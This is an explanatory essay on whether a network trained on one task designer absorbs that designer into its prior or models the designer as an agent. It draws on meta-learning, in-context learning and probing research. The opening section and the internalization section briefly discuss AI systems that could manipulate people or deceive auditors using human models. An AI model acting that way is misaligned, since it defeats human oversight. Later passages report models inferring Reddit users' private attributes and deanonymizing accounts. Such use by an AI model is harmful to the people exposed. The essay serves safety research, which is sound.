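# Why a learner may absorb a single task designer into its prior instead of representing the designer as an agent

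## What it means to absorb a designer or to represent one

A neural network that learns to predict its training data also picks up regularities that come from whoever made the data. Suppose a programmer trains a network only on number puzzles by one author, each giving the start of a series and asking for the next term. The author's habits (short rules, small whole numbers, a fondness for squares) stay the same throughout. Training can turn these habits into fixed expectations about puzzles, leaving the network nothing to find out about the author when it sees a new one. Now suppose the programmer trains another network on web pages, such as a retired cook's recipe and a complaint to an airline. The writer and the writer's purpose change with every page. The opening lines give clues to both, and a network that uses those clues will predict the rest of the page better.

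The *task designer* is the person, team or program whose choices determine which tasks a learner receives and how it is scored on them. The *task stream* is the sequence of tasks, and a *sample* is a unit the learner sees as a whole, such as a web page or a sheet of puzzles. The puzzle network has one designer for its whole stream. Does it then have any use for a representation of that designer?

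The answer bears on a proposal in AI safety. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* for more work on AI systems that do not model people. One reason was that if a system designing a city's transit network has a good model of what people approve of, a design that looks good to human auditors is weaker evidence that it is good. Another was that a faulty system with a good model of human psychology could manipulate people more easily. They thought an AI trained in a virtual world that software generates by rule was much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. But they conceded that even puzzle solving carries information about the people who designed the puzzles, and they left open what form that information takes inside a network. The form matters for their proposal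 because a stored model of someone with aims is more worrying than a stored fondness for squares, which is information about a person but of little help in deceiving one.

### Prior and posterior

In *meta-learning*, a system trains on many related tasks and so gets better at learning new ones. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how such systems "absorb structure in the task distribution" and gives the example of an agent that looks for rewards in mazes. If the agent trains in only one maze, it learns the way through that maze, but if it trains on a broad class of mazes, it learns how to explore an unfamiliar one. With only one designer, the puzzle network is in roughly the same position as the agent trained in a single maze.

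A *prior* is what a learner expects before seeing any of the current sample, and a *posterior* is what it expects after seeing some of it. Ortega and colleagues ask for the next number after 1, 2, 3, 4. Nearly everyone says 5, but 29 also fits, because the formula $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$ yields 1, 2, 3, 4, 29. Both answers are consistent with the four numbers shown, so the choice between them depends on the prior. The right prior depends in turn on who set the puzzle, since 29 is much more plausible if that person likes to set traps.

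Write $\theta$ for the *latent variable*, the quantity that shapes a sample without appearing in it. The best prediction of the next item $x_t$ from the earlier items $x_{<t}$ is then

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

Each candidate value of $\theta$ gives a prediction, and the posterior $P(\theta \mid x_{<t})$ sets its weight. Ortega and colleagues show that minimising prediction error over many tasks pushes a learner towards this rule, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that the tasks don't need to be labelled. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained agents with mathematically optimal ones on prediction and gambling tasks. The two behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough for one to simulate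 the other approximately. The formula describes the predictions that a well-trained network approaches, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the network does not explicitly run Bayes' rule over a written-down prior.

Suppose two authors write equal numbers of puzzle sheets, and each sheet is one sample. One author sets a trap in 2% of puzzles, the other in 50%, so the chance that the first puzzle on a sheet is a trap is 26%. If it is a trap, the probability that the second author made the sheet rises from 50% to 96%, and the chance that the next puzzle is a trap rises to about 48%. Now suppose a single author makes all the sheets and sets traps at random in 26% of puzzles. A trap in the first puzzle then doesn't change the chance of a trap in the next. The learner can store the 26% figure permanently in its weights, as part of what Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning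 by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, call a "learned prior", knowledge that a system extracts from earlier tasks and brings to new ones.

Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, studied something close to this contrast in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They observe that when all training tasks come from one prior, that prior ends up "baked into model weights", and only further training can change it. They therefore varied the prior between training episodes. Each episode opened with 20 small datasets generated under one prior, and the network then had to make predictions on a further dataset generated under the same prior. In one regression task, the centre of the prior lay anywhere between −8 and 8, and the trained network's predictions came very close to those of an explicit statistical calculation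 that estimated the centre from the same 20 datasets. The experiment shows that a network can learn to estimate a background condition from its input when that condition changes between episodes. But these priors are distributions over regression coefficients and don't involve anyone's aims, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would treat a human designer in the same way.

### Three ways to model a designer

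"The network models its designer" can mean different things. It may mean only that the learned prior reflects the designer's regularities, with no separate variable for the designer or the designer's goals. The puzzle network predicts squares because squares were common in training. This is an *absorbed designer*, and calling it a model of a person overstates what the network has learned.

A designer is *inferred* when the learner estimates something about the designer from part of each sample and uses that estimate to predict the rest. The learner needs to do this for the puzzle sheets because they have two authors.

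There is also a case between these two. Suppose the single author always wants about half the readers to solve each puzzle, and so sets harder series for a mathematics magazine than for a children's page. A network could store that goal in its weights and use the readership printed at the top of the sheet to work out what the author would set. It would not need to infer the goal, which never changes, but it would still represent the goal and use it in every prediction. We can call this a *fixed-purpose model*, meaning a model, stored in the weights, of a designer who pursues one constant goal by means that depend on circumstances.

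A learner with only one task designer does not need to infer which designer it faces. If the same author made every puzzle sheet, the probability of that author is 1 before the first puzzle and 1 after the last. The learner's weights could still hold either a list of the author's habits or a goal together with ways of reaching it, and both could fit the training data equally well. Much presumably depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the training data already contains the circumstances in which the learner will have to predict. If every readership the learner will ever meet occurs often in training, a separate habit for each readership works as well as a goal would. Inferring "no model of the designer" from "one designer" therefore requires a further premise, about coverage or about which solution training finds more easily.

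"One designer" is itself ambiguous, because the designer's identity, the designer's lasting goals and the intention behind a particular task can vary separately. An author may set puzzles to amuse for a year and then switch to teaching algebra. Conversely, five editors who follow the same house rules may be indistinguishable to a learner. And an author whose character and goals never change still has a different rule in mind for each puzzle. After 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 the rule is squares and the answer 36; tomorrow's rule may be to double and subtract one. To see what this does to the formula, split $\theta$ into the designer $d$, lasting goals included, and the intended rule $r$:

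$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x_{<t}) \sum_{r} P(r \mid d, x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid r, d, x_{<t}).$$

With one designer, the outer sum has a single term of weight 1. The inner sum remains, and the network still has to infer which rule the designer intended for the current task.

It is open to dispute whether that amounts to *intention-level inference*, which means predicting data by estimating what its maker was trying to achieve. "Squares" describes the series as much as the author's plan, and a network can search through candidate rules without representing anyone who chose among them. The author's purpose affects the prediction through $P(r \mid d, x_{<t})$, which favours some rules over others. A network may compute that term from a stored goal or from the frequencies of past rules.

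### Internalization and modeling

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew a similar, earlier distinction about an objective instead of a designer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a training process that selects a network by its score on some criterion, the *base objective*. The network may have become an optimizer, a system that searches for outputs that do well by an objective of its own. In "internalization", training adjusts the network's own objective until it matches the base objective. In "modeling", the base objective becomes part of the network's model of the world, while the network's own objective may remain different. Information about the base objective enters through changes to the weights in internalization, but it can enter through the network's inputs in modeling.

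The match with absorbed and inferred designers is imperfect. A base objective is a scoring criterion, whereas a task designer chose both the criterion and the tasks, and may have wanted something that neither captures. Absorbing a designer also differs from internalization, because a network can expect squares without having them as its objective. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that training can put information about the base objective into the weights without making it part of the network's own objective, for instance as "a prior on tasks".

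They also give a reason to expect such a prior early on. Each small piece of information about the base objective can independently improve the network's expectations about its coming tasks, so training can add these pieces one at a time, and the network doesn't need an explicit model of the training process. But they add that a network might later inspect its own prior over tasks and conclude that something had selected it for them, though this might take a much more advanced system. If they are right, a sufficiently capable reasoner that had absorbed its designer could still reconstruct one from habits in its own weights. The argument is theoretical, and they offer no experiment for it.

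### Telling the outcomes apart

One test is to stop training and give the network tasks from a new designer. If it has absorbed the old designer, it should keep assuming the old designer's habits and making the same mistakes. If it infers designers, it should adjust within the sample, at least when the new designer resembles designers from training. The test is rough because a network that models the old designer as an agent with a fixed purpose would fail too, and a network that has absorbed a designer may still adapt somewhat, since it has to work out the rule of each puzzle.

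To test whether a network has learned only a designer's habits or also represents the designer's goal, one has to keep the designer and change the circumstances. One could give the puzzle network a sheet headed "for retired engineers", a readership absent from training, and check whether it predicts the difficulty the author would choose for them. Hubinger and colleagues use the same logic for an agent's own objective. In their maze, every door is red during training, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors can show which of the two the agent learned. Passing the puzzle test would still leave some doubt, since a network might interpolate from magazine readers and children to engineers without representing what the author wants.

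Predictions can also agree where the underlying estimates differ. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a regression example in which two priors lead to the same average prediction, although one has a single peak and the other has two. To recover the underlying estimates, the paper generates many long continuations from the network and calculates the latent variable from each. Continuations from an empty prompt reveal the network's prior, and continuations from a given prompt reveal its posterior. In a test on a network trained on sequences of ones and zeros with a hidden bias, the spread of the recovered biases after a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros closely followed the exact posterior. One could generate whole sheets from the puzzle network in the same way and check whether they fall into several authors' styles that narrow to one after the first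 puzzle. With a single designer, there would be one style both before and after the first puzzle, whether the network had stored habits or a goal.

That leaves the network's internals. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property $y$ off the internal activations $h$ of a network, in the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activations, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts as a correlational finding, weaker than a causal one. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, likewise stresses that a probe can find information which the network never uses. For the causal claim researchers intervene, by altering the activations and watching the output. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*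 (2026) combines the two methods. A decoder read from an internal vector which of several random processes had generated the current sequence, and experiments that transplanted such vectors showed that the network's next prediction depended on them. Interventions of this kind often need matched examples that differ in the concept of interest, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that such data is more specialised than what a probe requires.

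When every task in a stream comes from one designer, an ordinary probe for the designer's identity cannot show whether the network represents that designer. The probe needs examples with contrasting labels, but here every example has the same label, so a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs the designer's name scores 100%. Belinkov describes probing as estimating the mutual information between a property and the activations, and a property that never varies has zero mutual information with anything. This would be true even if the network represented the designer in detail.

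Adding puzzles by a second author supplies the contrast but makes a probe's success hard to interpret. Belinkov reports work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example and was therefore useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those networks. A probe that distinguishes the two puzzle authors may have detected only that the second tends to use larger numbers. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that test questions leaked into a model's training data, also compares two sets of items and requires two controls: a run with randomised labels, and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets. A failed probe also proves little, because the information may be present at that point in the network in a form that no linear classifier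 can read.

A better test might look for something that varies while the designer's goal stays constant. If the puzzle network models the designer as having a fixed purpose, its activations should encode an estimate of how hard a given rule is for the stated readers, and changing that estimate should change which rule the network expects.

Another option is to compare networks instead of inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared language models before and after further training on a narrow subject. The experimenters averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of 10,000 unrelated texts. This average revealed the subject of the new training, and adding it to the activations made the model write text that resembled the training data. The experimenters attribute the effect to concepts that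 all the training samples share, and mixing in unrelated data mostly removed it. An absorbed designer could plausibly leave a similar offset that is present whatever the input, but so could a constant goal, and the offset alone would not distinguish them.

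## Sequences from one source and from many

We can calculate exactly how much a learner gains by inferring its designer if we replace the designer with something as simple as a biased coin. We call whatever produced a sample its *source*, $Z$. The sample consists of $n$ tokens $X_1,\dots,X_n$, where a token is a single item in a sequence, such as a word or the result of a toss. We assume that, given the source, the tokens are independent and all follow the same distribution, as tosses of a single coin do. A learner that gave probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next has a loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the loss is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

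### What inference saves

The lowest average log loss for predicting a variable $X$ without knowing its source $Z$ is the entropy, $H(X)$. With knowledge of the source, it is $H(X\mid Z)$. The difference, $I(Z;X)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z)$, is the mutual information between the source and $X$.

Now compare a predictor that ignores the source with one that infers it. The predictor that ignores it uses the average distribution over all sources for every token and pays $nH(X_1)$. The predictor that infers it updates its estimate after each token and pays $H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$. These costs break down as follows:

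$$nH(X_1) = nH(X_1\mid Z) + n\,I(Z;X_1),$$

$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n) = nH(X_1\mid Z) + I(Z;X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{saving} = n\,I(Z;X_1) - I(Z;X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the same identity for documents on random topics. The term $n\,I(Z;X_1)$ is the number of bits the learner would save if it were told the source at the start of each sample. The term $I(Z;X_1,\dots,X_n)$ is the number of extra bits it needs because it must infer the source from the tokens instead. With $D$ equally likely sources, the second term never exceeds $\log_2 D$ bits per sample, whereas the first grows with every token. Identifying one designer among a thousand therefore takes at most about 10 extra bits, however long the sample is.

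Inference saves nothing if there is only one source, because both terms are zero. It also saves nothing if each sample holds a single token, because the two terms are then equal. For example, if each sheet by the two trap-setting authors held only one puzzle, the network could predict a trap with 26% probability every time, as it would for a single author. So a learner can absorb many designers too, if it never sees enough of any one of them at a time. Inference saves nothing either if the sources all behave alike, as with the five editors who follow the same house rules.

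Inference does help if, for example, someone picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it 20 times. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Averaged over both coins, heads and tails are equally likely, so a predictor that ignores which coin was picked has an expected log loss of 1 bit per toss, or 20 bits in total. A predictor that knows the coin has an expected loss of 0.469 bits per toss, or 9.38 bits in total. A predictor that has to infer the coin loses at most 1 bit more in total than one that knows it, because there are only two equally likely coins.

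| Cost of 20 tosses, in bits | Two coins (0.9 and 0.1) | One coin (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Same average prediction every time | 20.00 | 9.38 |
| Inferring the coin from the tosses | at most 10.38 | 9.38 |
| Knowing the coin in advance | 9.38 | 9.38 |

The learner starts saving bits at the second toss. If the first toss is heads, the probability of the 0.9 coin rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of another head is 82%. The second toss therefore takes 0.68 bits to encode on average instead of 1. But if the learner only sees the 0.9 coin, the average distribution is that coin's distribution. Predicting heads with 90% probability every time encodes the whole sequence in 9.38 bits on average, and using the earlier tosses cannot reduce that number.

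Suppose instead that almost all of the stream comes from one source, with 99% of samples from the 0.9 coin and 1% from the other. Inference then saves only about 0.42 bits per sample on average, against 9.62 when the coins are equally common. All of this saving comes from the rare samples, where inference saves about 42 bits each. Training therefore rewards a network only slightly for telling designers apart when one of them contributes a tiny share of the tasks, although a network that never learns to do so will make large errors on that designer's tasks.

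### Coins, and single sources with memory

These results are for ideal predictors, and a trained network might not match them. To do so, it has to improve its predictions as it reads a sample, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) calculated how an ideal predictor's loss (its average prediction error per token) falls over the course of a sequence, for several artificial processes. They then trained small transformers on the same processes and compared their losses with the ideal ones.

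For a single biased coin, the ideal loss curve is flat, and the transformers' losses converged to it, so they predicted late tosses no better than early ones. The experimenters also trained transformers on a bag of coins whose probabilities of heads were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, drawing a new coin for each sequence. Here the losses fell as the sequence went on. With few coins in the bag, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the coin eventually shrinks exponentially, as it becomes clear which coin was drawn. With very many coins, the extra loss is close to $1/(2\ell)$ nats after $\ell$ tosses (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so doubling the number of tosses halves it.

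When Riechers and colleagues tested such a network on a fair coin, its loss rose before it fell. The first toss is evidence for a biased coin whichever way it lands, and it takes several more tosses to cancel that evidence. An ideal predictor with the same bag of coins makes the same temporary error. The other coins in the bag therefore affect how a network predicts a coin it was trained on.

In-context learning can also occur with only one source, because a single source can have memory. The calculation above excluded this by assuming independent tokens. Riechers and colleagues include a process that never produces two 1s in a row. After a 1 the next token must be 0, so one token of context helps a great deal, even though the same process generated every sequence. In another of their processes, the number of 1s between any two 0s is always even. This process has only two hidden states, but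 no fixed number of past tokens is always enough for the best prediction, and the excess loss shrinks gradually.

The shape of the curve also doesn't show whether the sequences come from one source or many. Excess loss falls as a power of the sequence length for a mixture of many coins, and also for a single process that produces matching brackets. If a network's predictions improve within a sample, a researcher can conclude that the sample contains something to infer. That could be the identity of the source or the current state of a single fixed source, such as the rule that a lone puzzle author has in mind.

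A network can store the constant part of a process in its weights and infer the rest from context. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on one of the last few tokens, through a table of transition probabilities that is the same for every sequence. Each sequence has its own randomly drawn proportions for how often the next token depends on the last one, the one before that, and so on. The trained transformers stored a close match to the shared table in their weights and estimated the proportions from the sequence in front of them. A good solution should reflect this division because it was built into the task, but the result shows that ordinary training can produce such a solution within one network.

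### Choosing from a stored list

With many coins or designers, inference can take two different forms, which Cagnetta and Christensen distinguish in their work on topics. In their model, a topic is a randomly drawn set of probabilities for the $K$ words of a vocabulary. Each of the $N$ training documents has one of $D$ topics and consists of $T$ words drawn independently from that topic, so word order carries no information.

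They compare two ideal predictors. The *specialised* predictor has all $D$ topics in store and weights their predictions by the posterior, as in the formula for a latent variable $\theta$, with the topic in place of $\theta$. The *in-context* predictor has no topics in store. It counts the words of the present document, adds one to each count, and predicts in proportion. After $\ell$ words, it gives a word $a$ the probability

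$$r(a)=\frac{C_a+1}{\ell+K},$$

where $C_a$ is the number of times $a$ has occurred so far.

Both predictors infer something about the source. The specialised predictor chooses from a stored list of topics, while the in-context predictor estimates the topic from scratch. Choosing requires seeing far fewer words. Two random topics differ by about 1 nat per word on average, so identifying the right one among $D$ stored topics takes about $\log D$ words (using the natural logarithm). That is 3 or 4 words for 32 topics and about 9 for 8,192. Cagnetta and Christensen call the exact constant heuristic, but their calculated loss curves shift with $\log D$ as expected.

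General inference must estimate $K-1$ separate numbers. It needs roughly $K$ words before it improves much on a uniform guess, and in long documents its loss is still about $(K-1)/(2\ell)$ nats per word higher than when the topic is known. With $K=2$ this is $1/(2\ell)$, the same as for a large bag of coins. With a vocabulary of 64 words, knowing the topic lowers the loss by about 0.42 nats per word compared with a uniform guess. After 128 words, the in-context predictor's loss is still 0.15 nats per word higher than with the topic known.

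The drawback of a stored list is that the learner has to acquire it. The training documents contain about $NT/D$ words on each topic. Learning a topic from them is the same estimation problem that the in-context predictor faces within one document, except that the learner can pool all documents on that topic. Putting $NT/D$ in place of $\ell$ gives the excess loss of a learner that uses its training data as well as possible:

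$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

The list therefore helps only once the number of training words, $NT$, is much larger than $DK$. With 1,000 documents of 128 words, a vocabulary of 64 and 32 topics, the formula gives a negligible excess of about 0.008 nats. With 8,192 topics it gives about 2 nats, nearly five times the largest possible benefit of knowing the topic. The formula is no longer valid at that point, which in practice means that the learner has not yet been able to learn the topics.

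Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers with $K=64$ and $T=128$ to see which predictor they would resemble. With 32 topics, the networks matched the specialised predictor on new documents about familiar topics, but on unfamiliar topics their loss was worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With 8,192 topics, they matched the in-context predictor on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. Across many other settings, the losses fell on a single curve when plotted against $NT/(DK)$, as the theory predicts, without any fitted constants.

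If the same holds for designers, a network that learns from a few of them will keep a list of their habits and use the first part of each sample to infer which designer produced it. This inference is useful even with two designers, provided they differ and the samples are long enough. It disappears only at $D=1$, because $\log D$ is then zero. By the pooling argument, all $NT$ words of training data then bear on one set of habits. In the example with 1,000 documents, that is 128,000 words, compared with at most 128 in the sample before the network, so the sample could add very little about the source.

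A stored list also complicates the test that introduces a new designer after training. A network with a list of 32 designers infers which one produced each sample, but it would still fail the test if the new designer weren't on the list. Distinguishing it from a network that has absorbed a single average designer would require testing it on the familiar designers as well, to see whether its predictions sharpen after the first few tokens.

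The list may also contain kinds of source instead of individual sources. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on input-output pairs from different families of functions. In one experiment, half the sequences came from linear functions with 20 non-zero coefficients and half from linear functions with 2. The network identified the family from the examples and then predicted about as well as networks trained on that family alone, although it had never seen that function. So it selected a family from a list and made a more general inference within that family.

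That general inference didn't extend beyond the families. A network trained on straight lines and sine waves could continue either, but its predictions became erratic when Yadlowsky and colleagues gave it points from a weighted sum of the two in which both had substantial weight. By analogy, a network that has learned from a writer of algebra puzzles and a writer of word games might do badly with someone who combines the two styles in each puzzle.

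### Why training favours one kind of inference over the other

The idea of a threshold in the number of sources goes back to *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Their transformers had to predict the output of a linear equation with eight coefficients from up to 16 noisy examples. The experimenters drew the training equations from a fixed list and varied its length. With lists of up to about 64 equations, the transformers performed like the best possible estimator that knows the list, but did badly on new equations.

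Networks trained on more equations moved away from that estimator. They crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 equations. Beyond it, more training data on the same equations brought them closer to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that doesn't use the list and works equally well for equations outside it. Oddly, the estimator that uses the list would have had a lower training loss, so the networks had learned to solve new problems at the expense of their training objective.

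Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A list of many sources predicts the training data better than a general rule, but it is longer to write down, and they assume that neural networks have a bias towards simpler solutions. They describe a network's output as a weighted average of what the list and the general rule would predict. In slightly simplified notation, the odds between the two weights after $s$ training steps are

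$$\log\frac{P(\text{list})}{P(\text{general})}=\gamma\,s^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta C(D).$$

Here $\Delta L(D)$ is how much lower the list's average loss is on training data, and $\Delta C(D)$ measures how much more complex the list is. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and an exponent within $\Delta C$, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

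Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network follows the general rule. As training continues, evidence for the list accumulates and may eventually outweigh its complexity, at which point the network stops handling new sources well. A longer list delays this. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on linear regression, a classification task and balls drawn from urns, the last of which is mathematically the same as the topic model. With three fitted constants, the account explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions, and it did comparably well on the other two tasks. The measure of complexity is probably the weakest part of the account because, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, the length of a compressed program need not reflect how hard the program is for a transformer to implement.

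Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens with very many sources. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only reinforced the general rule. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, the networks still drifted slowly towards the list, and the time until the list took over grew faster than linearly with the number of sources. Cagnetta and Christensen agree with Wurgaft and colleagues, at least for their own topic model. They argue that with unlimited data and training, any sufficiently expressive network must end up with the list unless something prevents it, such as regularisation or a limit on its size.

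They also object to calling the list "memorisation", as much of the earlier work does, because the network stores the $D$ topics, not the $N$ documents. Similarly, a network can store a designer's habits without storing any of the designer's puzzles.

With a single designer, there is no trade-off between loss and simplicity. A list with one entry predicts the training data at least as well as any general rule for inferring designers, and it should be simpler too. In the topic model, that entry consists of $K-1$ fixed probabilities, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen count about $K^2$ parameters in the family of rules from which a network would have to learn the add-one rule. For a vocabulary of 64 words, that is 63 numbers compared with roughly 4,000. So from the start of training, both loss and simplicity favour absorbing the designer into the prior.

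With several designers, the outcome depends on the size of the network, how many designers there are and how much they differ. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks moved towards the list more readily, and in the regression experiments larger networks needed a longer list before they adopted the general rule. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measures diversity by something other than the number of distinct tasks and finds a similar transition from a specialised to a general solution. A hundred designers from one firm might therefore provide less variety than ten who have never met.

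A single network can also use both methods. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers in which both forms of inference coexisted. For familiar tasks, the internal activations were weighted averages of a set of learned vectors, which is one way to implement a choice from a list. For unfamiliar tasks, the networks used a nearly separate set of directions in the activations. If networks treat designers in the same way, a researcher could look for a weighted average that moves towards one vector as the sample goes on. With one designer, there would be only one vector, so the average would be the constant offset that is hard to interpret.

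### Sources without goals

None of the sources in these experiments has a goal. A coin has only a probability of landing heads, and a topic is only a set of word frequencies. Once a network has learned these probabilities, there is nothing more to know about the source, so a stored habit and a fixed-purpose model must make the same predictions.

A designer's choices, however, can depend on circumstances, such as who will read a puzzle sheet. The identity still holds within each circumstance, so a network with one designer gains nothing by inferring who the designer is. But because a coin behaves the same way in all circumstances, experiments with coins can't show whether a network would store such a designer's habits one by one or the goal behind them.

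## Text by millions of authors with different purposes

The author of a text usually has a goal. Two travellers might describe the same three-hour delay in equally angry words, one to get a refund and the other to warn the public, but only the first is likely to give a booking number at the end. The author's purpose can therefore help predict words much later in the document.

Inferring the source helps only if the sources also differ and each one lasts for more than one token. Text usually meets both conditions. Web pages have millions of authors, and one person typically writes a whole letter or recipe. Exceptions include forum threads and company pages that a committee edits. Even with a million equally likely authors, inferring the right one takes at most about 20 bits per document.

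A network could hardly store an entry for each of these authors, because most contribute too few words for it to learn their habits. Purposes recur much more often than individual authors do. Thousands of people write complaints, so a network can learn from all of them what complaints have in common, and then recognise a new one from its opening lines.

### The argument from documents to agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models do estimate properties of the author. He starts from a simple account of how text comes about. An agent has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. These lead to a communicative intention $I$, which is what the agent means to convey in order to get what it wants, and the agent then puts the intention into words $U$:

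$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I).$$

The training data contains only $U$, but the hidden variables affect the words, so the words carry information about them. One of his examples is a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else the writer of such a sentence would believe, although hardly anyone in the training data believes that rutabagas are sentient. The latent-variable formula applies here too, with the agent's beliefs, desires and intention in place of $\theta$.

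Andreas claims that existing models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. He also claims that these representations influence what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions influence what they say. He doesn't attribute beliefs to the model as a whole, because a model that learns from authors who contradict each other has no single view of the world. It can simulate different views depending on the context.

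To illustrate both claims, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions in a set $\mathcal{A}$, a third believe those in a set $\mathcal{B}$, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an architecture older than the transformer, on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. When he set the network's initial state to the average state for $\mathcal{A}$-type articles, it wrote $\mathcal{A}$-type propositions 89% of the time.

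If we assume that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that each token is one proposition, then after five propositions the best possible classifier goes wrong only when an author who believes both sets happens to have drawn all five from the same one. This happens in about 2% of articles, so 98% accuracy is about the best possible, and the network's activations preserved practically all the available information about the author.

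However, a short program could reach the same accuracy by checking which set each proposition belongs to. The encyclopedia's authors also only list what they believe, so the experiment concerns beliefs and not desires. Andreas acknowledges that real authors write to achieve goals. If $\mathcal{A}$-types had written the entire encyclopedia, there would have been no need to infer an author's type.

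### Sentiment, objects and Professor Smith

The studies of real text that Andreas surveys date from 2017 to 2022. In the oldest, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive, and holding that neuron at an extreme value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

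Andreas counts the wish to express an attitude as a low-level communicative intention, but in a footnote he describes a desire as something that predicts an agent's actions and is independent of what the agent has observed. A reviewer's verdict depends heavily on their experience with the product, so the neuron seems closer to tracking an opinion. It would probably take the same value for a disappointed customer and a competitor posting a fake bad review, even though their goals are quite different.

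Li and colleagues (2021) found that language models track the states of objects in a story or a laboratory protocol. Linear probes recovered these states with up to 97% accuracy, and after the experimenters edited a beaker's representation from full to empty, the model never gave instructions to pour it out. This is good evidence that the models represent the situation an author describes, but little evidence about whether they represent the author.

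A study by Lin and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model responds to an author's goals. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to tell the truth, the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. The model may have responded to the professor's stated goal, or it may only have adopted the style of academic writing, in which popular myths are rarer.

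Andreas describes these findings as narrow slices of belief, desire and intention, each useful for a specific task and all in English. He also warns that a learner that has to discover hidden variables without labels often settles on the wrong ones.

### Facts about the writer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to guess eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4, the best of the nine, was right on its first guess in 85.5% of cases. Its accuracy was 98% for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% overall and the largest 66%. A guess counted as right if it agreed with human annotators, who could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web for the harder cases.

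GPT-4 can infer where a writer lives from small details. It deduced that one writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there. It still got about 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had removed explicit references to places.

None of the eight attributes is a purpose. Someone from Melbourne might mention a hook turn to complain, to make a joke or to give directions. The experiment also shows only that the models can infer these facts when asked, and they might not do so when continuing a text.

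Those scores are from 2023 models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) moves from inferring people's attributes to identifying them. It describes AI agents that try to find the person behind an online profile from a summary of it, and a system that links one person's accounts across platforms or periods. This is a more ambitious inference, but one can match two accounts by hometown and profession without knowing why their owner wrote any of the posts.

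### Truthful and untruthful authors

A writer's truthfulness is more closely related to their aims than their age or location is. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that truthful sources are also alike in other ways, such as formality, so a model can group them into a "persona". The model could then infer from the context which persona is likely to be writing and answer accordingly.

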